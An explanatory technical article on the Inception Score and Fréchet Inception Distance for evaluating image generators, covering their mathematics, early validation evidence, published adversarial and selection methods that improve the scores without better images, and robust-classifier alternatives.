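# Gaming Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance: how learned realism metrics improve without better images

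## What do Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance measure?

Inception Score (IS), introduced in 2016, and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017, are automatic measures of how well an image generator works. A generator is a model that produces images, usually from random noise and sometimes from a class label or text. To compute either measure, a researcher runs a large batch of the generator's images through Inception-v3, a neural network trained to classify photographs, and summarizes the network's outputs as a single number. FID has remained in use through several generations of generators. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a replacement, still describes FID as the de facto standard, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) calls it a standard tool for a task that has no perfect metric.

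### Why a generator needs a score computed from samples

The classical test of a probabilistic model is its likelihood, the probability it assigns to data it has not seen. Many image generators, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), do not compute this probability. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random noise into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. The trained generator can produce any number of images, but an evaluator has only those images to judge it by. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, call such a model a black box.

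Researchers first worked around this with Parzen windows. They drew samples from the generator, put a small Gaussian bump on each one, and computed the likelihood of real test images under the sum of the bumps. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) used the method despite its poor performance in high dimensions, on the grounds that nothing better existed for models without an explicit density. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) collected Parzen estimates, where higher is better, for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A GAN scored 225, samples from the true distribution scored 243, and a simple model based on k-means, a clustering method, scored 313. Researchers could therefore improve a score by moving away from the real data even before IS existed.

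An exact likelihood would not show how good a model's samples look either. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from an excellent model and 99% from white noise. Nearly all of its samples are useless, yet its log-likelihood for an image is at most ln 100, about 4.61, below the excellent model's. The gap between two models on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, can run into the thousands. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces flawless pictures but has a terrible likelihood on new ones. Sample quality is therefore nearly independent of likelihood and needs its own measurement.

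People can judge how realistic generated images look, but their judgments vary with the conditions and are slow to collect. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tell generated images from real ones. The results depended on the task setup and the workers' motivation, and they changed drastically when workers got feedback on their mistakes, which taught them where to look for flaws. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), who introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, computed it every 1,000 training updates in some runs, which is too often for human raters to keep up. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) similarly explains that automatic metrics remain in use because they are reproducible and large human studies are often impractical.

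### The network that both scores use

ImageNet is a dataset of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog, vehicles and household objects. Inception-v3, the network of *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), is a classifier for those classes. (The name Inception comes partly from an internet meme, "we need to go deeper", which *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) duly cites.)

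Near its end, Inception-v3 produces 2,048 feature maps, each an 8×8 grid that records how strongly a learned pattern is present at each location in the image. The network averages each map over its 64 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers per image, called the penultimate features. An affine transformation (weighted sums plus constants) converts these into 1,000 class scores, and a softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. IS uses these probabilities, while FID uses the penultimate features.

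*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes that only a single affine step separates the two layers, so the features correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes. Matching the predicted classes of generated images to those of real ones can therefore lower FID. The paper adds that the features need not capture anything that does not help the network classify. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) similarly argues that training for recognition makes features insensitive to texture, sharpness and local coherence, which people notice at once. This is somewhat at odds with another remark by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Either way, the features retain what helped with classification in 2015, and nobody selected them to match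 human perception.

### Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues wanted to reward two things. Each image should contain a recognizable object, so the classifier should be confident about it. And the images should differ from one another, so the predicted classes should vary across the whole batch. Write $p(y|x)$ for the class probabilities of image $x$, and $p(y)$ for the average of those probabilities over all generated images. Then

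$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))]\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. IS is therefore high when the prediction for a typical image differs greatly from the average prediction. The exponential only spreads the values out to make them easier to compare.

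Taking logarithms and splitting the fraction gives

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y|x)\ln p(y|x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y|x)\ln p(y).$$

The first term is $-H(y|x)$, where $H(y|x)$ is the average entropy (uncertainty) of the prediction for a single image. In the second term $\ln p(y)$ does not depend on the image, so averaging over images turns $p(y|x)$ into $p(y)$, and the term with its minus sign becomes $H(y)$, the entropy of the batch as a whole. So

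$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x).$$

This difference is the mutual information between image and class, which measures how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the predicted class. Seeing the image cannot, on average, increase that uncertainty, so the difference is at least zero and IS is at least 1. A generator that always emits the same picture scores exactly 1. Entropy over 1,000 classes is at most ln 1000, and $H(y|x)$ cannot be negative, so IS cannot exceed 1,000. A generator reaches 1,000 only if the classifier assigns probability 1 to a single class for every image and the images are divided equally among all 1,000 classes.

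Suppose a two-class classifier gives half the images the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), so $H(y)=\ln 2\approx 0.693$. Each prediction has entropy $-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.325$. The difference is 0.368, so IS is $e^{0.368}\approx 1.445$. If the classifier becomes fully confident, with (1, 0) for one half and (0, 1) for the other, $H(y|x)$ drops to zero and IS rises to 2, the maximum for two classes. IS rises because the classifier is more confident, whether or not the images have improved.

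The IS formula does not include real images, and real data do not maximize it. Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with two classes of real data that form overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The generator with the highest IS puts half its output at minus infinity and half at plus infinity, where the classifier is certain, and scores 2. Even a generator that scatters points evenly between −100 and 100 beats the true distribution, because many of the true distribution's points lie in the middle, where the classes overlap and the classifier's uncertainty lowers the score.

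The same effect shows up on photographs. Barratt and Sharma measured the average entropy of Inception-v3's predictions at 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation photographs, 4.664 bits for CIFAR-10 training images and 6.512 bits for images of random pixels. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, an average of 1.97 bits gives an IS of 1000/2^1.97, or about 255. A set of images can therefore score between 255 and the maximum of 1,000 only if the network's predictions have lower average entropy than they do for real ImageNet photographs. The CIFAR-10 average is closer to that of random pixels than to that of ImageNet photographs, even though researchers have reported IS on CIFAR-10 more often than on any other dataset.

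In *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017) tracked the two entropies separately while training on CIFAR-10. The batch entropy $H(y)$, which should rise as a generator becomes more varied, usually fell. They also found that the average prediction entropy for real photographs was 2.14 for trucks and 3.80 for birds, so on the usual reading a real truck counts as a better image than a real bird. They conclude that IS mainly measures diversity and that no reliable evidence ties it to the quality of single images. Variation within a class does not raise the score, so a generator that memorized one convincing picture per class and kept repeating the set could score close to 1,000.

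### Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues designed FID to repair the most obvious gap in IS, the absence of real data. Their procedure passes all the training images through Inception-v3 and records the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ of the 2,048 features. It then generates 50,000 images and computes the same two quantities, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$. The distance is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

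and lower is better. The first part is the squared distance between the two averages: it is large if, say, the generated images excite some feature much more than the real ones do. The second part compares spreads. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix, so $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$ are the total variances of the two sets. The subtracted term grows as the two spreads come to agree in size and direction, and it cancels the rest exactly when the covariances are equal. Because a covariance matrix also records which features rise and fall together, a generator with the right amount of variation in every feature, but in the wrong combinations, still pays a penalty.

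*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the FID formula to a 1957 paper in which the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet asked how to define a distance between two probability distributions. The idea is to pair the points of two distributions so that the average squared gap within pairs is as small as possible. That minimum is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. It is generally hard to compute, but for two Gaussians (multidimensional bell curves) it has the closed form above. FID is therefore an exact distance between two Gaussians fitted to the features, but only a proxy for the distance between the feature distributions themselves.

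In one dimension, FID is $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If a feature has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 on real images, and mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3 on generated ones, the means contribute $0.2^2=0.04$ and the standard deviations contribute $(0.5-0.3)^2=0.04$, so FID is 0.08. A second generator with the correct standard deviation and a mean that is off by 0.283 would also get 0.08. The score therefore doesn't show whether a generator makes the wrong things or too few different things. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues list this merging of resemblance and variety among the metric's known defects.

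A more basic limit is that different distributions can have the same mean and covariance, so many imperfect generators can have an FID of zero. Suppose the real feature again follows a bell curve with mean 1.0 and deviation 0.5, and a generator produces the value 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The generator's values have the same mean and deviation, so FID is exactly zero, although the generator never produces a value near 1.0, where real images are most common. *MIND* makes this point in general form as a reason why FID is not a proper distance between distributions. Heusel and colleagues wrote that they kept only the first two moments "for practical reasons". They chose the Gaussian because it has the maximum entropy for a given mean and covariance, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those two. But the Gaussian fits real features badly. According to *Evaluating Generative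 Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, they often have several peaks and lean to one side.

A symmetric 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, all of which evaluators have to estimate from samples. They usually generate 10,000 or 50,000 images, and the estimate has a bias that depends on how many they use.

### The evidence that first won trust

Salimans and colleagues compared IS with human judgment. They showed Mechanical Turk workers an even mix of real CIFAR-10 images and images from their best generator, and the workers classified 78.7% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of the generated images by IS, accuracy fell to 71.4%. The highest-scoring images therefore fooled people more often, as they should if IS measures realism. Across variants of their model, the scores also agreed with the researchers'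 own impressions of quality. Real data scored highest, and generators that had partly collapsed onto a few images scored low.

This evidence is real but limited, since it comes from one generator on one dataset and a drop of 7.3 percentage points. The workers were also lenient judges, since the researchers could sort the unfiltered images with over 95% accuracy, though they did not report their accuracy on the filtered ones. Most importantly, nobody had trained the generator to score well on IS, so the experiment shows that IS carries information about realism among images made for some other purpose.

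Heusel and colleagues validated FID by testing it on damaged photographs. They computed the reference statistics on all of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, then applied six kinds of disturbance, each at several strengths, to 50,000 randomly chosen images: Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl, salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white), and replacing up to 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose steadily with the strength of the damage in all six tests. For comparison, they turned IS into a distance by subtracting it from its maximum. This distance should also have risen, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell.

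The comparison somewhat favoured FID. Inception Score depends on confident and varied ImageNet predictions, and ImageNet has no class for faces, so the score was poorly suited to CelebA, while FID had the undamaged faces for reference. The result still counts in FID's favour, since people do want to score generators of faces. Heusel and colleagues also described FID as consistent with human judgment, but the evidence for that is weaker. They offer the disturbance curves and some sheets of generated faces at FIDs from 500 down to 3, with no ratings by people. A survey is hardly needed to show that heavier noise looks worse. But the test shows only that certain kinds of visible damage raise FID, not that whatever lowers FID must remove visible damage. Every researcher who reports a lower FID as progress relies on that second claim.

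### Gaming, and three kinds of pressure

Salimans and colleagues, who introduced IS, wrote that it should serve only as a rough guide for models trained by some independent criterion, because "directly optimizing Inception score will lead to the generation of adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network gives a chosen output although a person sees no reason for it. For example, a classifier might label a picture of static "container ship" with near certainty. Researchers had known since 2013 that such inputs exist for image classifiers. IS rises with classifier confidence, so an optimizer can raise it by finding static that the classifier labels confidently, without producing recognizable objects. Salimans and colleagues also mention that they had less success when they trained a generator on a closely related objective than when they used IS only to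 evaluate.

Gaming Inception Score (IS) or Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) means improving the score without making the images correspondingly more realistic or their variety more faithful. This need not be deliberate. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe "intentional or accidental distortions" of FID, and a laboratory that follows ordinary good practice can cause accidental ones without noticing. Gaming depends on how strongly someone optimizes for the score, which is commonly done in three ways.

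One way to optimize for a metric is to choose among models. A researcher trains several versions, or saves one version at many points during training, and keeps whichever scores best. Heusel and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced FID. They picked learning rates for which FID (or, for text, another distance) kept decreasing, and stopped training when it no longer fell. Their new training rule reached an FID of 12.5 on CelebA, compared with 21.4 for the standard rule. They tuned both rules in the same way, so the two FIDs can be compared fairly, but FID was no longer an independent check on image quality. Barratt and Sharma warn that using IS to choose stopping points, settings or architectures is indirect optimization and will also tend toward adversarial examples, though they argue this without measuring it. The effect is probably mild in any single project, because a few dozen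 candidates, all trained on some other objective, are unlikely to include anything bizarre. Barratt and Sharma expect the effect across the whole field to become significant only if researchers keep optimizing for IS over a long period.

Another way to improve the score is to select among samples. The researcher leaves the generator unchanged, draws more images from it than the score needs, and submits a favourable subset. Salimans and colleagues selected images this way with their top-1% filter, and the chosen images looked more real to the workers. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected images to lower FID, the score improved a great deal but the images hardly improved. The outcome depends on which image features the selection favours, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

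The most effective way to game a score is to follow its gradient. Inception-v3 is differentiable, so one can compute how a small change to each pixel of an image, or each weight of a generator, would improve the score. Selection depends on a good candidate turning up by chance, whereas a gradient shows at every step how to adjust all the values, of which even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072. This is easy with IS, and Barratt and Sharma reached nearly perfect scores starting from noise. FID long seemed better protected because it is computed over a whole population of images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) explains that a reliable estimate needs some 50,000 images, while a typical training step handles between 64 and 1,024, and that computing gradients through the full population at every step takes more compute than most projects have. The paper then presents a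 method for getting round this.

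## Can images be altered to earn a high score without looking better?

Barratt and Sharma's recipe for a near-perfect IS starts from any image $x$ and one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, say class $j$. Inception-v3 gives the image some probability $p(y=j|x)$ of belonging to that class. Barratt and Sharma then apply the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, p(y=j|x)\big)$$

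The method updates each image 100 times, with $\epsilon = 0.001$, to raise the probability that the classifier assigns to class $j$. The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the rate at which that probability would rise or fall as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each step moves every pixel value by 0.001 in the direction that favours class $j$. The target for the next image is class $j+1$, and the cycle restarts after 1,000 images. The pixel updates make each prediction confident and the cycling spreads the predictions evenly over the classes, which are the two properties that IS rewards.

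No pixel value can change by more than 0.1 in total. These tiny changes work because there are so many of them and they all push the probability up. To a first approximation, one step raises the probability by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and a 299×299 colour image, the usual input size for Inception-v3, has 268,203 pixel values.

Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels and reached an IS of 986.10. The natural logarithm of that score is 6.894, which is 0.014 nats below the maximum of ln 1000, or 6.908 (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Because the batch entropy cannot exceed ln 1000, the average entropy of a single prediction is at most 0.014 nats, or 0.02 bits. The average for real ImageNet photographs was 1.97 bits. By this measure, the network's predictions are about a hundred times less uncertain for the altered static than for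 photographs.

They also started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and reached a score of about 900 (the paper prints both 900.15 and 900.10). Real CIFAR-10 images score between 9.7 and 11.2, depending on the version of Inception, and the best published generators of the time scored around 10. According to Barratt and Sharma, the altered images look no more like natural images than the GAN's original output did. This result is more worrying than the one with static, which anyone can recognize, because these samples look like ordinary GAN output of modest quality. A score of 900 would arouse suspicion, but stopping the updates early could presumably produce a more believable one.

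The attack also doesn't have to run for long, because it needs only one image per class. A generator that repeats one memorized picture for each of the 1,000 classes can get an Inception Score close to 1,000, and repeating 1,000 fixed images of static, one for each class, would score just as high.

A better classifier would not fully solve this. In Barratt and Sharma's example of the bell curves at −1 and +1, the classifier is already the best possible one, yet points at plus and minus infinity score higher than the real data. If each curve has variance 2, the classifier's probability for the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is 73% at $x=1$ and 99.995% at $x=10$, and the true distribution scores only about 1.22 out of a possible 2. The classifier's near-certainty about very distant points is correct, so they are not adversarial examples. On photographs, the network's sensitivity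 to tiny changes is a second problem, and a perfect network would remove only that one.

### Attacking FID one image at a time

FID's gradient takes a lot of computation because the score depends on a whole population of images. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, avoided computing it. For each real photograph, they took an image of random noise and adjusted it over 100 gradient steps until its Inception features were close to the photograph's. If every noise image has nearly the same features as its photograph, the two sets have nearly the same means and covariances, so FID is close to zero. To raise IS, they picked a random class for each noise image and adjusted the image toward that class, much as Barratt and Sharma had done.

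They also ran the attacks in reverse, altering real photographs to worsen their scores, with pixel changes limited to 0.005 and 0.01. They lowered IS by reducing the network's confidence in its current prediction, and raised FID by pushing each photograph's features as far as possible from their original values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and the altered photographs look the same as the originals.

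| Images | CIFAR-10 IS | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet IS | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unaltered | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| Real, changed by up to 0.005 | 2.62 | 142.45 | 3.08 | 3,013.33 |
| Real, changed by up to 0.01 | 2.50 | 473.19 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |
| Noise optimized for the score | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports an FID of 291.59 for a generator that was trained to run in many steps and produces no sensible images when run in one. Photographs with an invisible change scored 27 times worse than that. By contrast, the noise images' FID of 1.05 is better than the same paper's 1.68 for real ImageNet validation photographs measured against the training set. The comparison somewhat favors the noise, because Alfarra and colleagues fitted it to the features of particular real images, while validation photographs are new.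 On CIFAR-10, the noise scored 9.94, while *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, 2020) reports an FID of 14.73 for BigGAN, a leading GAN of 2018.

The IS attack was weaker than Barratt and Sharma's. On ImageNet, the noise reached an IS of 136.82, well below the score of real photographs. The update rule may explain the difference, since a sign step moves every pixel value the full distance even where the gradient is tiny, but neither paper tests this.

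Alfarra and colleagues' experiments don't quite establish their conclusion that GAN designers could improve their scores by adding imperceptible perturbations to their images. The small perturbations all made scores worse, and the images with good scores were plain noise, made with no limit on how much the pixels could change. Barratt and Sharma's altered GAN images come close to establishing the conclusion for IS, but these pixel attacks don't establish it for FID.

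The researchers also tried attacking through a generator, with quite different results. StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces photorealistic faces, turns a vector of random numbers into an image. When they altered only that vector, FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68, but the faces had obvious artifacts. An attacker who controls only the vector is limited to images the generator can produce, whereas changing pixels directly allows any image.

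Truncation pulls StyleGAN2's internal vectors toward their average, which makes the faces cleaner but also more alike. At a strong setting, it worsened FID from 2.65 to 21.81. Alfarra and colleagues take this as a sign that FID misjudges quality, but the result seems less damaging to FID than they suggest, because FID is supposed to penalize a loss of variety.

### Replacing the judge with a robust one

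Alfarra and colleagues traced the pixel attacks to the Inception network and retrained it to resist them. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its loss $\mathcal{L}$ (its error) on each image $x$ with label $y$. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of the image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\kappa}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

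Each training step searches for the perturbation $\delta$, of length at most $\kappa$, that most increases the network's classification error, then trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. A larger $\kappa$ makes the network more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. The researchers trained networks with $\kappa=64$ and $\kappa=128$ and computed the Fréchet distance in each network's feature space, calling the result R-FID.

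They then repeated the attack on ImageNet photographs against the new networks. With changes of up to 0.01, R-FID rose to 21.0 for the less robust network and 4.5 for the more robust one, compared with 7,929 for ordinary FID. These numbers are not directly comparable, because every feature space has its own scale. A fairer test compares the attack's effect on R-FID with that of visible damage. With $\kappa=128$, mild Gaussian noise gave 16.65 and mild blur 15.54, so an invisible attack now raises R-FID less than visible damage does. The noise images still had an R-FID of 340 after optimization against the robust network, and on CIFAR-10 a robust version of IS gave such images 1.01, almost the lowest possible score. A longer or cleverer search might produce stronger attacks than the 100 gradient steps used here.

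But the robust network's scores conflict with human judgment in a different way. StyleGAN2's faces look impressive and have an ordinary FID of 2.6, yet their R-FID from real faces is 113.8. The R-FID between two halves of the real face dataset is only 0.006, so the metric does not give large values for everything. Alfarra and colleagues infer that the robust network is better at telling generated images from real ones. That may be right, but they did not ask people whether they could see a difference, and a metric can separate two sets of images by a trace no viewer would care about.

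Robust training also changes what happens when someone optimizes an image toward a class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) followed the gradient to raise the probability of a chosen class, essentially as Barratt and Sharma had done, but they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, another standard image classifier. Their images contain recognizable dogs, birds and fish. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, compared with about 77% for the Inception-v3 networks that Barratt and Sharma tested. Accuracy therefore doesn't seem to be what makes a network safe to optimize against.

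The allowed changes were of similar size in the two experiments. Santurkar and colleagues allowed each image to change by a total distance of 40, which over a 224×224 colour image is typically about 0.1 per pixel value, assuming both papers count pixel values from 0 to 1. The starting points differed, because Santurkar and colleagues began from random draws that imitate the average colours and coarse layout of the target class, which gave the optimizer a head start. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) offers a closer comparison. It uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many steps, and steers each step with a classifier's gradient. With the same random seed and class label, steering by a robust classifier gave better images than steering by an ordinary one, in the paper's own assessment.

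On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' images had an IS of 259.0, ahead of BigGAN's 233.1, but an FID of 36.0, nearly five times BigGAN's 7.4. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN had the higher IS, 9.22 to 7.5. Image size affects IS (BigGAN's is only 166.5 at 128×128), and the classifier's ImageNet images were 224×224 while BigGAN's were 256×256. Santurkar and colleagues do not claim to have beaten BigGAN, and they describe their samples as "essentially adversarial examples". Such examples tend to work on networks other than the one they were made for, and so produce the confident predictions that raise IS. The images had become recognizable, but IS overstated their quality, even though the optimization never used the Inception network that computed it.

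The same problem arises outside image generation, in research on model inversion attacks, which reconstruct a person's face from a recognition system trained on it. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a separate Inception-v3 classifier identifies the right person. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that the classifier may recognize a face that no human would, or miss facial structure that is plainly visible. The paper therefore scores the same saved images with both an ordinary Inception classifier and an adversarially trained one.

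### Nobody submits static, but people do choose by score

One objection is that researchers do not publish models that generate static. They use IS or FID only to choose among models trained to produce realistic images, which optimizes the score much less strongly than following its gradient does.

*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) provides some data on how weak that pressure is. The study trained several hundred generators on ImageNet and found that repeating the same recipe with a different random seed moved FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a finished model. The spread between seeds was still small, with a standard deviation of about 1.3% of the average, and the paper advises treating any smaller gap as inconclusive. If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best of ten seeds would improve FID by about 2%, and the best of a hundred by a little over 3%.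 By contrast, Barratt and Sharma used the gradient to multiply IS by roughly 90. A lab that picks its luckiest run therefore gets a small unearned advantage, but its generator is very unlikely to be producing adversarial images.

Selecting by IS reliably weeds out failures. The generator with an FID of 291.59 had an IS of 2.0, while the same network run for its intended 50 steps had an IS of 288.5. Rejecting the first version doesn't require a subtle metric, but an automatic check that catches it is useful during training.

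Choosing by IS becomes risky when the candidates are closer together, or when the images are not of ImageNet objects. Jung (2017), in *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces*, trained GANs on the celebrity faces of CelebA, adding small modules that shift the random input away from regions where the generator makes mistakes. A generator with one module had an IS of 1.62, and a large sheet of its samples contained no completely broken faces. Another generator, trained with three modules but run without them, produced mostly severely broken faces and scored 2.58, the highest of any generated set in the comparison. That was fairly close to the score for real photographs, 3.29 (a caption in the paper gives 3.2). Choosing among these models by IS would have meant keeping the one with mostly broken faces, even though nobody had attacked the network.

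Jung attributes this to IS's reliance on the last and most abstract layer of the network, which should be insensitive to noise and distortion. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* makes a related point about recognition features and names global pooling, the averaging of each feature over the whole image, as one cause. After that averaging, little may remain to show whether an eye is in the right place. This can explain why the distorted faces did not score lower than the good ones, but not why they scored higher. Variety more likely explains the higher score. Jung's modules made backgrounds more uniform and turned more faces to the front. Distorted faces may also activate a wider range of ImageNet classes, none of which is a face. The low score of the good faces may therefore partly reflect a real loss of variety.

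Choosing a model by its score can go wrong on ImageNet too. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* trained versions of one generator that differed only in the number of recent images used for a running estimate of FID, from 5,000 to 500,000. The version with 500,000 had the highest IS, 294.4, but the worst FDr^6. This measure divides the generator's Fréchet distance by that of real validation images and averages the result over six feature spaces, so real images score 1. That version's FDr^6 was 17.67, compared with 13.70 for the generator before this training and 10.91 for the version with 50,000 images. Choosing by IS would therefore have picked the worst version by FDr^6, while choosing by FID would have picked the best. FDr^6 is itself an automatic metric, so this shows that the metrics disagree but doesn't prove that the images looked worse.

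Small gaps in IS can also come from the software. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with two implementations of Inception-v3 whose accuracies differ by half a percentage point, and got 9.7 and 10.9. Real ImageNet photographs score 250.74 in Alfarra and colleagues' experiments and 232.2 in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. Comparing generators by IS makes sense only if the same copy of the network scored all of them.

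IS is of little use for judging recent ImageNet generators, because they already score higher than real photographs. In the main comparison in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, all the generators score between 256.7 and 318.8, while real validation photographs score 232.2. Yet when people compared real photographs with images from the paper's most preferred generator, which scores 310.1, they chose the photographs more often. Picking the generator with the highest IS in that range means picking the one whose images get the most confident and evenly spread class predictions, a combination on which all the candidates already exceed real photographs.

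## Why does matching ImageNet classes lower FID?

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without changing any pixels, unlike the attacks described so far. They drew five times as many images from a trained face generator as are needed to compute FID, then selected a subset that cut FID by two thirds, although the selected images looked much like the rest. The selection worked because FID depends heavily on which ImageNet classes Inception-v3 recognizes in the images, even when they show something ImageNet has no class for.

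### From features to class scores

The affine step from Inception-v3's features $f$ to its class scores, called logits, is

$$z = Wf + b,$$

where $W$ is a fixed table of weights with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, and $b$ is a fixed list of constants. If the features of a set of images have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logits have mean $W\mu+b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^T$. Two sets with an FID of zero therefore agree on the average score of every class, on how much that score varies, and on which classes tend to score highly together. A generator of faces can't reach zero without getting "seat belt" right.

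Two sets of images could agree on all the logit statistics and still have a large FID, because $W$ turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any class score. To see whether this happens in practice, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance from features and from logits for many snapshots of StyleGAN2 during training. The two distances were almost perfectly correlated, though they warn that other architectures or training set-ups might behave differently. More convincingly, selecting faces to match only the logits lowered FID by 58.1%, most of the 66.4% reduction they got by matching the features.

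The faces come from FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 portraits. Inception-v3 has no class for faces, so it labels a portrait "bow tie", "seat belt" or "mortarboard". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use the term "fringe features" for these responses to classes that are not the subject of the image.

*Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three photographs. Two show the same person, but Inception-v3 classifies one as "groom" and the other as "microphone". It also classifies the third, which shows someone else, as "microphone". The two "microphone" pictures are closer together in Inception features than the two pictures of the same person.

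### Which parts of a face move FID

Grad-CAM is a standard technique for showing which regions of an image influenced a classifier's decision. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adapted it to FID, which took some ingenuity because FID has no value for a single image. They computed the mean $\mu_g$ and covariance of 49,999 generated images in advance and then added the image of interest as number 50,000. With $N = 50{,}000$ and $f$ the new image's features, the mean becomes

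$$\mu'_g = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mu_g + \frac{1}{N}\,f,$$

and the covariance changes in a similar way. One can then calculate how FID would respond to a small change in any of the activations $A^k_{ij}$, where $k$ is one of the 2,048 feature maps and $i,j$ is a position in its 8×8 grid. The importance of map $k$ is the average squared response,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2,$$

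and the heat map is the weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$, enlarged to the size of the picture.

Because the network averages each feature map, a change at one position affects FID as much as the same change at any other. So $\alpha_k$ measures only how much FID depends on pattern $k$, and the locations in the heat map come from where that pattern is active in the picture. Squaring also removes the sign, so a bright region is not necessarily a flaw, only a place where a change could raise or lower FID.

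On StyleGAN2's faces, the bright regions usually lay outside the face. They matched well with where the top predicted class would be (the belt, the tie, the hat), even though the calculation never uses the class predictions. FID was still more sensitive to the surroundings than to the face when its sensitivity was averaged over 50,000 generated faces. On LSUN Cat, a dataset of cat pictures, the bright regions were mostly on the cat because ImageNet has several classes of cat, though some were on background objects such as a washbasin.

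To check the maps, the researchers split each picture's pixels into an important half and an unimportant half, then added Gaussian noise to one half at a time. Noise in the important half raised FID more. This is evidence that the maps show which parts of a picture FID is more sensitive to, but it doesn't mean that a generator could ruin the faces without raising its FID.

### Removing a seat belt from the score

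Suppose a single feature is 1 if a picture contains something like a seat belt and 0 if it doesn't. Real Inception features take many values, but the principle is the same. If the feature is 1 in 20% of real images and 10% of generated ones, the means are 0.2 and 0.1, and their squared difference contributes 0.01 to FID. A feature that is 1 with frequency $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.4 for the real images and 0.3 for the generated ones. The squared difference between these adds another 0.01, for a total of 0.02.

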